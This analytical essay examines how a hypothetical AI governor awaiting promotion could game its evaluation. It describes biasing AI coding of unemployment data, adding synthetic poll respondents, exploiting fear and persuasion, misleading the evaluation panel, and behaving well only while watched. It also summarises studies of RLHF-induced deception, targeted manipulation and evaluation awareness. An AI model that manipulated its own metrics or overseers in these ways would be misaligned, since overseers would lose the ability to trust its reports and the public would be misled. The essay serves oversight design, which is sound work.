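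The jobs revisions came out on the morning of the dismissal, and Adriana Kugler, a governor of the Federal Reserve, announced her resignation that afternoon. Bloom and colleagues adjusted for the revisions using the index's behaviour around earlier revisions, which left a rise of 118.4 points. On Google News they found 253 articles from that week that mentioned uncertainty, of which 47 (18.6%) also mentioned McEntarfer or her bureau. They therefore attributed 18.6% of the remaining rise, or 22.0 points, to her dismissal.

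Earlier research, co-written by Bloom, had associated a 90-point rise in the monthly index with a 1.1% fall in industrial production. Scaling this to 22 points and a single week, and applying it to an annual GDP of $31.1 trillion, gives

1.1% × (22.0 / 90) × (12 / 52) × $31.1 trillion ≈ $19.3 billion.

The bureau's budget was $704 million. The loss was therefore about $27 for each dollar of budget, which the paper gives as "about $25".

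Two choices in this calculation have a large effect on the answer. Bloom and colleagues also tried comparing articles that mentioned McEntarfer with articles that mentioned Kugler, which attributes 70.4% of the rise to the dismissal. And they reported what happens if the uncertainty counts as lasting a month instead of a week. Dividing their results by the budget gives these losses per dollar:

| Share of the rise due to the dismissal | Uncertainty lasting a week | Uncertainty lasting a month |
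|---|---|---|
| 18.6% | $27 | $119 |
| 70.4% | $104 | $450 |

The true figure could also be much lower than $25. The calculation takes an effect on industrial production, which swings more than the rest of the economy, and applies it to a full year of GDP. If output stayed lower for only three months, the loss would fall to about $7 per dollar. If firms postponed investments for just a few weeks, the loss might be close to zero. Bloom and colleagues think that some of the spending never happened, but they do not measure this.

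The $25 figure compares the harm from one dismissal with the bureau's whole budget, so even if it is accurate, it does not mean that giving the bureau another dollar would produce $25 of benefits. The April 2026 version by Bloom and colleagues also carries a notice that it had not yet been peer-reviewed. The study is reasonable evidence that an attack on a statistical agency can be expensive, but very weak evidence of the size of the cost.

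An event study also depends on the attack being public. McEntarfer's name appeared in 400 Google News results in the week after her dismissal, and in none during the month before. If an AI governor slowly changed how a statistical office classified jobseekers, there would be no such headlines and the study would have no date to use.

### The levers an AI governor would hold

In the invented region, the assembly still has to approve each of the AI governor's orders, so the governor has little formal power over the statistical office at first. How much more it gets when it is promoted depends on whether its authority over employment policy includes the office that measures employment.

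| Lever | Before promotion | After promotion, if its authority covers the office |
|---|---|---|
| Head of the office | Recommends candidates | Appoints and dismisses |
| Definitions | Proposes changes | Orders changes |
| Early access | Has it if it processes the office's data | Can demand it |
| Delaying or ending a series | Argues that the series costs too much | Stops it |
| Budget | Drafts the plan that the assembly votes on | Sets it |
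| Prosecution | Sends prosecutors a complaint | The same, unless prosecutors also answer to it |

The powers in the middle column would attract little attention, since drafting a budget or a shortlist looks like routine staff work, but they could matter a great deal. If the assembly accepts nine out of ten of the governor's budget proposals, the governor nearly sets the office's budget.

Control over the statistical office also makes later promotions easier to win, because a governor that gains this authority at one stage can choose the people who will compile its record for the next. The assembly could reduce this risk by withholding the authority at every promotion, but it would also have to stop asking the governor for advice about the office.

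Moreno had to ask INDEC's staff for the names of the shops, and staff who refused could talk to journalists. An AI governor that already runs the office's software would not need the staff's help.

### AI inside a statistical office

Statistical offices already use machine learning for clerical work. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reads written descriptions of workplace injuries, such as a cleaner's fall on a wet floor, and codes each one by job, injury and cause. It began automating some of this coding in 2014, and by the end of the decade a neural network was assigning more than 80% of the codes. In 2017 the bureau estimated that the network made 39% fewer errors than the manual process.

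Other offices have tried machine learning for the next steps in production. Italy's statistics institute tested a neural network to fill in missing education levels for its census, and it did about as well as a standard statistical method. Britain's statistics office tested a model that predicts which income records in a household survey a clerk will need to correct, and has since experimented with language models that assign industry codes based on descriptions of a job. None of these systems governs anything, and an understaffed office has good reason to use them.

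An AI program can classify people with high accuracy and still produce a wrong unemployment rate if its errors mostly go in one direction. Suppose the region's register contains 73,000 people, of whom 33,000 are plainly unemployed. The program classifies the other 40,000 as unemployed or not from written notes about their situation, such as "two mornings a week at my brother's garage". In truth half of them count as unemployed, so the correct total is 53,000, or 5.3% of a labour force of one million.

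If the program gets 92% of the notes right, it makes 3,200 mistakes. When it wrongly counts 1,600 people as unemployed and wrongly leaves out another 1,600, the mistakes cancel and the rate is still 5.3%. But if every mistake turns an unemployed person into an employed one, the total falls to 49,800. The published rate is then 4.98%, and the AI governor passes the 5% test with the help of a program that is exactly as accurate as before. In general, if the program misses m unemployed people and wrongly adds f others, the published rate changes by

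(f − m) / L,

where L is the labour force. Overall accuracy depends on f + m, so an accuracy figure contains no information about this difference.

A clerk could detect such a large bias by coding 1,000 randomly chosen notes without seeing the program's answers, and would expect to find about 80 mistakes, all in the same direction. A smaller bias is easier to miss. If the true rate were 5.1%, the governor would need only 1,000 more errors in its favour than against it. In a check of 200 notes, the clerk would find about ten errors in the governor's favour and six against it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

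Missing values can bias a statistic without any manipulation. Suppose 20,000 people do not answer the office's questions, and a model fills in their answers using last year's pattern, when 20% of such people were unemployed. The model adds 4,000 people to the unemployment count. If a recession has since raised the share to 30%, it should have added 6,000. The published unemployment rate is then 0.2 percentage points too low, which makes the governor look better while the economy is getting worse.

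Budget cuts increase the number of values that a statistical office has to estimate. In mid-2025, when the BLS was collecting fewer prices, it estimated about a third of missing prices from those of less comparable goods or places, up from around a tenth in normal times. It used a conventional statistical method, but an AI model would face the same shortage of good data.

Checking for errors can distort a statistic even when every correction is right. Suppose 2,000 people in the region have found jobs but remain on the register as unemployed, while the register wrongly leaves out 2,000 others who are out of work. These errors cancel out in the total. If a program finds all the errors of the first kind and none of the second, it removes 2,000 people from the count, and the unemployment rate falls from 5.3% to 5.1%. An auditor who reviewed those corrections would approve them all. The auditor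 would have to look for errors the program hadn't corrected to find the problem.

### Using AI and depending on the AI governor

These biases can arise in any office that uses AI, and the office can usually correct them if it controls the program. It can keep a fixed version, test it on notes that clerks have already coded, and rerun last year's notes after an update. If unemployment falls by 0.3 points in the same quarter as the update, the office can measure how much of the fall came from the new program.

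An office that depends on the AI governor can do much less. The governor would code the notes that determine its own promotion, and it could code them differently in the quarter of the vote. If it also chose which notes the clerks rechecked, it could send them only those it had coded correctly. Buying a separate copy of the governor's model would prevent some of this, although the two copies might still cooperate, as the OpenAI agents did.

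An office could come to depend on the AI governor gradually and for good reasons. If a third of its senior posts were empty and the governor offered to code the notes for free, accepting would save money and might reduce errors. A few years later, the clerks who used to do the work would have left. Replacing the governor's program would then mean publishing late or not at all, and the governor could truthfully argue that its help was essential.

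A practical test is whether the office could produce next quarter's rate without the governor. Coding the region's 40,000 notes by hand would take about 1,330 hours at two minutes a note, so nine clerks could finish in a month. Rechecking 1,000 notes would take one clerk about a week. A national office with millions of records could not return to full manual coding so easily, but people could still code a random sample large enough to estimate the rate without the AI.

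## Distorting polls and surveys of the public

Even if the unemployment rate is reported honestly, the AI governor in the invented region also needs at least 55% of 1,500 people polled to approve of its work. Suppose only 52% of the region approves. The governor could close the gap by adding false respondents, changing what real people tell the interviewer, or changing what they think. Adding false respondents and frightening people into saying they approve are both plainly tampering, because the poll then no longer measures the region's opinion. Persuasion is harder to object to, since the poll stays accurate and elected leaders do it too.

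### Adding false respondents

In a poll of 1,500 people, 52% approval means 780 approving answers. If the governor adds 100 more, the poll shows 880 out of 1,600, which is exactly 55%. In general, the number of false answers needed is

x = n(t − p) / (1 − t),

where n is the number of real respondents, p is true approval and t is the target. If the polling firm stops at 1,500 interviews, each false respondent also takes a real person's place, and 94 are enough. With true approval at 54.5%, adding 17 would do.

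Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, tested whether a synthetic respondent, an AI agent posing as a human survey-taker, could take an online poll undetected. He gave his agent 20 attention checks, which are questions designed to catch bots and careless people, 300 times each. It made 10 mistakes in 6,000 trials, a pass rate of 99.8%.

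He also instructed the agent to favour one party. It still reported the party affiliation he had assigned it, but presidential approval in its answers moved from 34% to either 98% or zero, depending on which party he chose. A pollster who checked that the sample had the right mix of Democrats and Republicans would therefore have found nothing wrong.

Westwood then calculated how many false answers would have changed which candidate led in seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign. The polls averaged 1,599 respondents. It would have taken 10 to 52 false answers, depending on the poll, and 55 to 97 to put the new leader ahead by more than the margin of error. The numbers are small because the race was close. In a poll of 1,599 people, a lead of one percentage point is 16 people.

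Westwood calculated this from published results, without adding false respondents to any of the polls. Averaging several polls would not necessarily have prevented the distortion. In his simulation of ten polls, adding fewer than 30 false answers to each of five made a narrow lead look like a tie.

### How common synthetic respondents are

An AI agent's ability to pass a survey's checks doesn't show that many agents are taking surveys. Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues looked for AI agents among 5,200 respondents from ten platforms in *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (2026). They flagged 11–16% of responses on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small paid tasks. On every other platform they flagged 1% or less, and the flagged responses looked more like those of older scripted bots than of modern AI agents.

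Prolific, which recruits people for surveys, funded the study and built the detector, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* Two of the authors work for Prolific and a third used to advise it. Its chief executive, Phelim Bradley, called the threat "more hypothetical than empirical" in an open letter that also advertises a refund for any customer who finds an AI agent in their data.

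In testing, the detector caught all 125 surveys completed by AI agents and wrongly flagged none of 124 completed by people. With only 125 AI surveys, its true miss rate could still be about 2.4%. More importantly, those surveys came from only five agents, so the detector could do worse on one that Prolific had not tried. Westwood, who declined an invitation to collaborate on the study, told Retraction Watch that nobody can verify its claims because Prolific has not given outside researchers access to the tool.

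Prolific's interest in the results is a reason for caution, but the figures are also low for its competitors, and a study slanted to sell Prolific's services would probably have made those competitors look worse. The study's other main finding, that panels which recruit their own members get better answers from humans than marketplaces do, suits the company better. Chen, Urminsky and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, ran their own detection tests on seven platforms and found that the results varied widely.

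Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) also argue, in *Reply to Westwood*, that Westwood showed less than his title suggests. They point out that completing a survey from a link is much easier than going undetected in a managed panel, where an agent needs an account with a believable history and the company compares its device and behaviour with those of other members. They also complain that Westwood withheld code. He says he held back only the scripts that submit answers to a live survey, to prevent misuse.

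PNAS, which had published Westwood's paper, rejected this reply in May 2026, and its authors posted it themselves. Two of them have ties to Prolific and also worked on the prevalence study, so the two criticisms are not independent. Westwood's paper won the journal's Cozzarelli Prize, according to Dartmouth's *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study*, but the prize doesn't resolve the criticism about panels.

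Westwood and Samuel Frederick have since argued, in a 2026 letter answering other critics, that contamination by AI is "real and substantial". Rothschild and colleagues object that the letter's rate is for people who seemed to use AI for help, and that nothing indicates Westwood and Frederick first applied the usual quality controls. Rothschild and colleagues also say the letter omits the questionnaire and the sampling method. If it does, the rate is hard to interpret.

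*Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research*, by Rilla, Werner and colleagues at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development (2025), gives a much higher figure. It describes a pilot study on Prolific in which 45% of participants copied or pasted text on a page with an open-ended question. That figure would include anyone who pasted the question into a translation program. The main study blocked copying and pasting and added other protections, and 4.7% of participants still tried to copy or paste. Rilla and colleagues offer the pilot as an illustration rather than a finding, but elsewhere they write of "evidently LLM-mediated responses in up to 45% of submissions", which is more than a count of copying and pasting can support.

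Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, treat the 45% as an upper bound. In their own surveys of 250 people in summer 2025, they found that under 10% of participants on Prolific and over 80% on MTurk had used AI to help write at least one answer. They found no autonomous agents on either platform.

| What the researchers counted | Prolific | MTurk | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who copied or pasted on one page | 45% | – | Rilla and colleagues, pilot |
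| People who tried to after a block | 4.7% | – | Rilla and colleagues, main study |
| People who seemed to use AI for a written answer | under 10% | over 80% | Xu and Malkin |
| Responses flagged as automated | 1% or less | 11–16% | Gordon and colleagues |

The rows disagree mostly because they measure different quantities. Many people ask a chatbot to help them write an answer, but few completed surveys outside MTurk seem to come from a machine acting alone. For an approval poll, the last row matters most, because someone who wants help with wording can still tick "approve" or "disapprove" for themselves. But *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, a review of this evidence, warns that consulting an AI can shape how people arrive at an answer as well as how they phrase it. If a chatbot ran on the same model as the AI governor, people in the region who asked it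 about employment policy before a poll might get the governor's own view.

At present rates, false respondents would not get the governor promoted. If 1% of the 1,500 were synthetic and all of them approved, approval would rise from 52% to about 52.5%. But the people who run bots today mostly want the payment and have no reason to push the answers in one direction. Westwood estimates that an AI can complete a survey for about five cents, when a typical survey pays $1.50. An AI governor would want to influence the results, so it might pay for responses even where a fraudster would lose money. In *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026) also consider current prevalence a poor guide to the future, because agents that anyone can run without usage fees have removed much of the cost that limited the number of false respondents.

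Detecting false respondents from their answers looks unpromising so far. In *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026), detectors performed close to chance at identifying surveys completed wholly by AI agents. A method that combined four behavioural cues across all of a respondent's answers raised the average score from 0.61 to 0.75, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Prolific's detector did far better in Prolific's own tests, but it checked the respondent's "environment" rather than what they wrote.

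### Why random samples are safer

A synthetic respondent usually gets into a poll by volunteering for an online panel and waiting for an invitation. In a probability sample, nobody can volunteer, because the pollster draws people at random from a known list, such as all addresses in the region. Westwood says that polls that dial random telephone numbers or sample addresses are probably immune to his attack.

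The region's polling firm interviews its 1,500 people by telephone, so it would be fairly well protected against synthetic respondents if it dialled at random. The AI governor could try to weaken that protection by pointing out that an online panel costs much less. The saving would be real, and the assembly might agree to the switch without considering synthetic respondents.

Low response rates could also make a random sample easier to corrupt. Suppose people complete the interview on only 5% of calls, so the firm dials 30,000 numbers to get its 1,500 interviews. If the governor controlled one number in 300 and always answered in a convincing voice, it would add 100 approving respondents. In a region with 1.5 million telephone numbers, that would take 5,000 lines. A private fraudster would struggle to get that many, but a government's own offices might already have them. The firm could reduce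 the risk by excluding numbers that belong to public bodies, or by sending interviewers to people's homes.

Online panels could instead check each member's identity. Westwood notes that this raises privacy concerns and doesn't guarantee that the person who passed the check is the one answering. People in the region may also be less willing to say they disapprove of the government if they have just shown their identity card.

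### Fear and the answers people give

If an AI governor also handles benefit claims, people may be careful about what they tell pollsters even if the governor never threatens anyone. For example, a woman waiting for a decision on her housing benefit may wonder whether the governor can link her phone number to her claim. Even if she knows that the polling firm promises confidentiality, she may decide it is safer to say she approves of the governor.

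A small share of false answers would be enough to change a poll's result. If 52% of people approve of the AI governor and one in 16 of the rest falsely says they do, the poll will show 55% approval.

Political scientists have studied this kind of caution in countries where people have reason to fear the government. Marcus Tannenberg's *The Autocratic Bias* (2022) uses surveys of more than 228,000 people in 37 African countries. An independent research network ran the surveys, but many respondents, when asked, said they thought the government had sent the interviewers. In the more autocratic countries, people who believed this gave noticeably more favourable answers about trust, approval and corruption. This pattern did not appear in the more democratic countries, or for harmless questions in any country.

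Respondents who thought the government was running the survey may have differed from the others in ways the analysis missed. Still, the comparison between autocratic and democratic countries points to fear rather than, say, general politeness. It also suggests that a true promise of independence is not enough if respondents do not believe it. The region's polling firm might have no connection with the AI governor, but people could reasonably assume that a system that runs most public services also sees their answers.

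A list experiment lets people express a view without revealing it to the interviewer. The pollster splits the sample at random. One half hears a list of three harmless items and says only *how many* they support. The other half hears the same list plus the sensitive item, such as "the AI governor's work". If the first half supports 1.40 items on average and the second half 1.90, the difference of 0.50 means that about 50% of people support the governor.

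Timothy Frye, Scott Gehlbach and colleagues used this method in Russia in early 2015 and estimated support for Vladimir Putin at about 80% (*Is Putin's Popularity Real?*, 2017). That was within ten points of what people said when asked directly, so most of his reported popularity seemed genuine at the time. Darrel Robinson and Tannenberg found a much bigger gap in an online survey in China, where direct questions overstated support for the regime by around 25 percentage points (*Self-Censorship of Regime Support in Authoritarian States*, 2019). Some of the gap in such studies may not come from fear, because people tend to undercount when a list gets longer. The amount of concealment evidently varies between countries and probably between years, so the assembly couldn't subtract a standard correction from the governor's approval.

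A list experiment is also too imprecise for the region's rule. With 1,500 people split into two halves, and a typical standard deviation of 0.9 items in their answers, the estimate would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points. Asking all 1,500 people the question directly would give a margin of about 2.5 points. To match that with a list experiment, the firm would need to interview roughly 19,500 people. With only 1,500, the assembly could find out whether fear is adding 20 points to the governor's approval, but not whether it is adding three.

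### Whom to ask, and how

Frightened or discontented people can also refuse to take part. If 5.65% of calls to people who approve of the governor end in a completed interview, against 5% of calls to everyone else, approvers are 13% more likely to be counted, and 52% real approval becomes 55% in the poll. The overall response rate would still be an ordinary 5% or so, so nobody would notice the difference from that rate alone.

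An AI governor could make people who approve of it more likely than its critics to answer a poll, without changing the questions or the recorded answers. If it knows when the polling firm will call, it can pay a seasonal bonus the week before. If it can set the schedule, it can have the calls made while shift workers are asleep. Weighting the sample by age, sex and district would correct for some of this, but not for a difference in response rates between approvers and critics of the same age, sex and district.

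Approval in a poll can also rise about three points without any change in who answers or what they say. Suppose 52% approve, 42% disapprove and 6% don't know. If the firm leaves out the don't-knows, approval becomes 52 out of 94, or 55.3%. Many pollsters report results this way, and this is honest provided that the assembly had the same method in mind when it chose 55%.

Question wording leaves more room for manipulation. Adding "Now that unemployment has fallen" to "Do you approve of the AI governor's work?" changes the question, even if unemployment really has fallen. Asking first about the new nursing courses would remind people of something they like, while asking first about benefit delays would remind them of something they dislike. The assembly can easily prevent most of this by setting the wording, the order and the treatment of "don't know" answers before the first poll and keeping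 them the same. It would have to resist later proposals to improve the questionnaire, including some good ones.

### How well AI persuades

The AI governor could also influence a poll's results by talking to the people who will answer it, without changing the poll itself. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in four experiments involving 6,923 people. The UK government's AI Security Institute, where several of the researchers work, supported the study.

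In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100. They then chatted by text, typically for about 14 minutes, with an AI or a human who argued for that position, and rated their agreement again. Nobody told them which kind of partner they had. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

The strongest human opponents were 56 competitive debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved people by 8.3 points more than the control conversation did, and the AI beat them by a further 4.6 points. The AI beat 19 professional canvassers, who had typically held around 10,000 conversations in their careers, by 5.9 points.

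Forty-three of the debaters came back for eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards the AI still beat them by 4.1 points. Its advantage vanished only when Hackenburg and colleagues made it write as briefly and as slowly as the debaters.

The researchers think the AI won mainly by supplying more information. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed down, and the number of claims correlated closely with the change in opinion across the groups. Inaccurate claims were associated with about as much persuasion as accurate ones. People could also hardly tell the two apart. The share of a partner's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether people felt the partner had lied or made things up.

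In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had previously raised funds for the charity. The canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence relative to the control group, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

Most of the effect on opinions wore off. In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again, five to ten months after their conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. In the donation experiment, the researchers detected no effect after about four and a half months. They had not preregistered this follow-up, but the decline is so steep that this hardly affects the conclusion.

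### What persuasion could do to the region's poll

These effects are shifts on an agreement scale, and nobody has measured how well an AI argues for its own record. As a rough guide, suppose one conversation with the AI governor raises a person's chance of approving by 12.9 percentage points. To gain three points in the poll, the governor would have to talk to about 23% of adults shortly beforehand. If all the conversations took place ten months earlier and the effect faded to 1.9 points, even talking to every adult in the region would not gain three points.

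Getting people to listen would be the hard part. Participants in the experiments were paid, but most residents would not spend 14 minutes discussing employment policy with a government chatbot. Unemployed people have to deal with the governor at the job centre, but there are only 53,000 of them, about 3% of the region's 1.6 million adults, so persuading them would add about 0.4 points to its approval. If the governor also answered questions about taxes, schools and doctors' appointments, it could reach nearly everyone, and a few favourable sentences in each reply might add up over a year. The experiments do not show whether they would, because each conversation was a single, deliberate attempt to persuade.

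The effects of persuasion fade, so the timing of the poll matters. A governor that knows the date can concentrate its conversations in the week before. If the polling firm picks its dates at random and keeps them secret, the governor has to keep persuading people all year, which takes more effort and gives journalists and residents more chances to notice.

### An update that users liked too much

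On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, but began to reverse the update three days later because the new version was too good at pleasing people. Users had found that the chatbot flattered them and praised obviously bad ideas.

In its account of the episode, *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. It thought that this and other changes had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. Before its release, the new version did well in automated evaluations and in a trial with a small share of users. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released it because the evaluation and trial results were positive.

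Nothing suggests that the model was seeking promotion or understood what a thumbs-up was for. Training favoured answers that people liked at the moment they read them, just as selection can favour a system whose habits happen to inflate its report. OpenAI trained the model for approval, then used approval as part of the evidence that the update was safe to release. An assembly would make much the same mistake if it trained its AI governor on residents' ratings and then promoted it on an approval poll. OpenAI could go back to the previous version within days, which an assembly might not be able to do.

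The withdrawal also shows that users' later reactions can correct their first ones, since public complaints alerted the company. The complaints came because flattery is easy to recognise when a chatbot overdoes it. A model that flattered people somewhat less might have kept its thumbs-up ratings and attracted no complaints.

### Campaigning and manipulation

Elected leaders also want approval. They announce good news before elections, leave out bad news, and hire people who know which phrases win support. If that is legitimate, an AI governor that explains its record to residents seems to do nothing worse, and banning it from speaking would leave residents with less information about who governs them.

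This objection is partly right, because residents should be able to hear the AI governor's account, and a governor with good policies may deserve more approval once people know about them. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that persuasion with many factual claims could leave citizens better informed, depending on how accurate the claims are and what people would otherwise have heard.

But rivals can answer a politician's campaign, and it ends in a vote that makes a decision people can usually reverse at the next election. The assembly uses its poll as evidence of how well the governor has performed, and the last promotion may be permanent. If the governor talks 3% of residents into approving, the poll still measures approval correctly, but it is weaker evidence of whether the policies worked. A president's approval rating has the same defect when clever advertising has raised it, but no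 country gives its president permanent powers for getting 55% in four polls.

Checking whether the governor's claims are true is an obvious but weak test of its account. It could accurately tell a man that unemployment has fallen to 5.0% without mentioning that 3,000 people have temporary jobs sweeping parks that end on Friday. It could also make 37 accurate claims in 15 minutes, more than anyone could weigh. Telling people that they are talking to an AI would probably not protect them much, since research cited by Hackenburg and colleagues found that labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

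A better test is whether other people can answer the governor's account of its record. If the governor publishes a single report, its critics can read it and point out the park-sweepers. If it instead tells pensioners about clean air and young parents about nursing courses in a million private conversations, each selection of facts might be accurate, but no critic would see them all. The setting also matters. A statement about the governor's record is campaigning when made in a public debate, but it puts pressure on a woman when it appears in a message about whether she will receive her housing benefit, even if every word is true.

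The assembly could also measure how much of the governor's approval depends on its messages. Suppose it chooses 20,000 adults at random and forbids the governor to discuss its record with them. The firm then polls 1,500 of these people and 1,500 others. If 52% of the first group approve and 58% of the second, the messages are probably responsible for most of the difference. A three-point difference would be harder to establish, because the margin of error for one quarter's comparison is about 3.6 points. Combining four quarters of polls would halve that margin. The comparison would also miss the effect of messages that residents pass on to one another, since people in the first group could still hear them from neighbours.

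A difference between the groups would not prove manipulation, because some people who heard from the governor may have learned about policies that had helped them. To distinguish manipulation from accurate information, the assembly could show one random group the governor's account and another the same account with a critic's reply. If approval rises only in the first group, the account probably raised it by leaving something out. If approval rises in both groups, the increase is more likely to reflect what the governor has done.

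The critic would need to be about as persuasive as the governor. Otherwise the rise would survive just because the governor argued better. The evidence from the debating champions suggests that a human critic with a few hours to prepare would lose. The assembly would probably need another AI to write the reply, and that AI must not gain anything from the governor's promotion.

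## Shaping what the evaluators believe

The seven panel members in the invented region can reach the wrong verdict if the AI governor chooses what they read, even if nobody has tampered with the register, the statistical office or the poll. Suppose 12,000 people left the jobseekers' register last quarter, 3,000 of them to sweep parks during the week of the count. The governor's report describes twelve of the 12,000, all of them welders or nurses with lasting jobs. A panel member who telephoned all twelve would find that the report describes them accurately.

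A summary of statistics can mislead in the same way. If the office publishes 60 figures about the region and the governor's policies have affected none of them, about half will improve by chance. The best ten will have improved by about 1.5 standard deviations on average, so a summary of only those ten would look like a success. The panel could prevent this by choosing its ten figures before the year starts, but it could then miss problems that nobody thought of in advance, and noticing those is part of its job.

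In what researchers call "consultancy", one consultant argues for an answer, and a less expert judge questions the consultant and then decides. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that in experiments with human consultants, many of the judges' errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

### Training that makes mistakes convincing

An AI can become good at shaping what evaluators believe without anyone intending it. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards a model for answers that people rate highly, though a cheaper program that imitates the raters usually assigns the rewards. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this training makes a model's mistakes harder to spot.

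Researchers trained small models to answer questions about long passages, with an argument for each answer, and to write short programs. They then paid 35 experienced readers and ten computing and engineering students to judge output from before and after training, on 250 questions for each task. The judges did not know which version they were judging. The readers had three minutes for each answer. The students had ten minutes for each program, could run their own tests, and earned more for correct judgments.

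| Task and source of rewards | Rise in human approval | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of the same task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general chatbot ratings | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' actual accuracy barely changed. After training, they invented more plausible evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their programs also became harder to read, so the students relied on writing a few tests, and some faulty programs passed all of them. One such program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests. Before training, the model's attempt at the same problem had passed 58.3%, but its error was easy to find.

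The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, up from 540), so carelessness doesn't explain the result. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for actual correctness instead, the models misled people far less often. The models were small by today's standards and the judges were short of time, so the percentages may not apply to a promotion panel. The same problem would probably arise there, though, because officials who can't check a policy's effects will also reward whatever convinces them.

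A majority vote cancels out individual mistakes only while a typical member is more likely to be right than wrong. If each of seven members independently has a 41% chance of approving a bad governor, a majority will approve it 31% of the time. If each member's chance rises to 65.1%, a majority will approve it 80% of the time.

### Targeting the people who are easiest to win over

The governor doesn't have to mislead every evaluator. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes a small chatbot trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users asked for support with problems such as a temptation to take drugs. Only some of them would reward the chatbot for encouraging them to give in.

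Even when only 2% of users were susceptible in this way, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background and encourage them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between this chatbot and the original.

As a safeguard, Williams and colleagues had another AI model remove harmful conversations from the training data, which often reduced the harm. But in a ticket-booking task where the booking tool always failed, the chatbot still learned to deceive users. Instead of falsely saying that it had booked the ticket, as it did without the filter, it talked users out of travelling, for example by mentioning bad weather, which is harder to recognise as dishonest.

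The users were AI models playing characters, many of them made gullible on purpose, so the experiment shows how little susceptibility the training needed but not how many real people would respond this way. Williams and colleagues also note that a model usually knows nothing about the paid raters who grade it, so it can exploit only weaknesses that raters have in common. An AI governor would know its panel far better, because it would have seven names and perhaps three years of each member's questions.

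Suppose each member of a panel has a 41% chance of wrongly approving the governor. If the governor secures one member's approval in advance, the chance that a majority wrongly approves it rises from 31% to 48%. If it secures two, the chance rises to 68%. The other members might see nothing unusual, because the governor would have no reason to treat them differently.

### Behaving well during the test

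The governor could also mislead the panel by behaving well only until its promotion. In ordinary tests of AI models, this kind of deception depends on evaluation awareness, the ability to tell a test from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured this ability in 12 models. It used 746 records, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked the models questions such as whether the person making the request already seemed to know what a good response would look like.

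Given one record of each kind, a model would pick out the test 76% to 89% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model from each of three leading companies did better than its predecessors. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) notes that in a similar 2025 study by Joe Needham and colleagues, the best model was still worse at this than people.

These results concern what models can do when asked. Models mention the possibility of a test less often on their own. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 did so in about 9% of the transcripts from one alignment evaluation. A model can recognise a test without mentioning it, so such counts probably underestimate how often models recognise tests.

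It is less clear how much awareness changes behaviour. In *SayDo* (2026), which tests models that control robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous tasks where its reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, and in 39% of the others. This correlation doesn't show that suspicion made the model safer, because the tasks that looked most like tests may have differed in other ways. One model in the study reasoned that it was in a simulation and that refusing might be the correct response, but then decided that the test "probably wants the pour done" and carried out the pour.

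A September 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, gives more direct evidence. The researchers trained models not to take covert actions, meaning actions they hide from the people they work for. The researchers then saw fewer covert actions, but the training also made the models more aware of their situation, so part of the improvement may have come from recognising the tests. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) adds that the rate of covert actions changed when the researchers inserted or removed reasoning about being tested. It also cites a 2026 experiment on other models in which such changes had little or no effect. Awareness of being tested therefore seems to matter for some models and some kinds of behaviour, but nobody can yet predict which.

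An AI governor would know that the panel was judging it even if it had no skill at detecting tests, because the promotion rule is public and the governor knows in every quarter whether officials can still veto its orders. If half of all candidates would govern well in any circumstances, and the other half only while a bad quarter could prevent their promotion, both kinds would produce four good quarters. The probability of having the second kind would therefore stay at 50%. Even if the second kind governed badly in 5% of quarters during the trial, four good quarters would lower that probability only to 45%, and ten years of good quarters would lower it to 11%.

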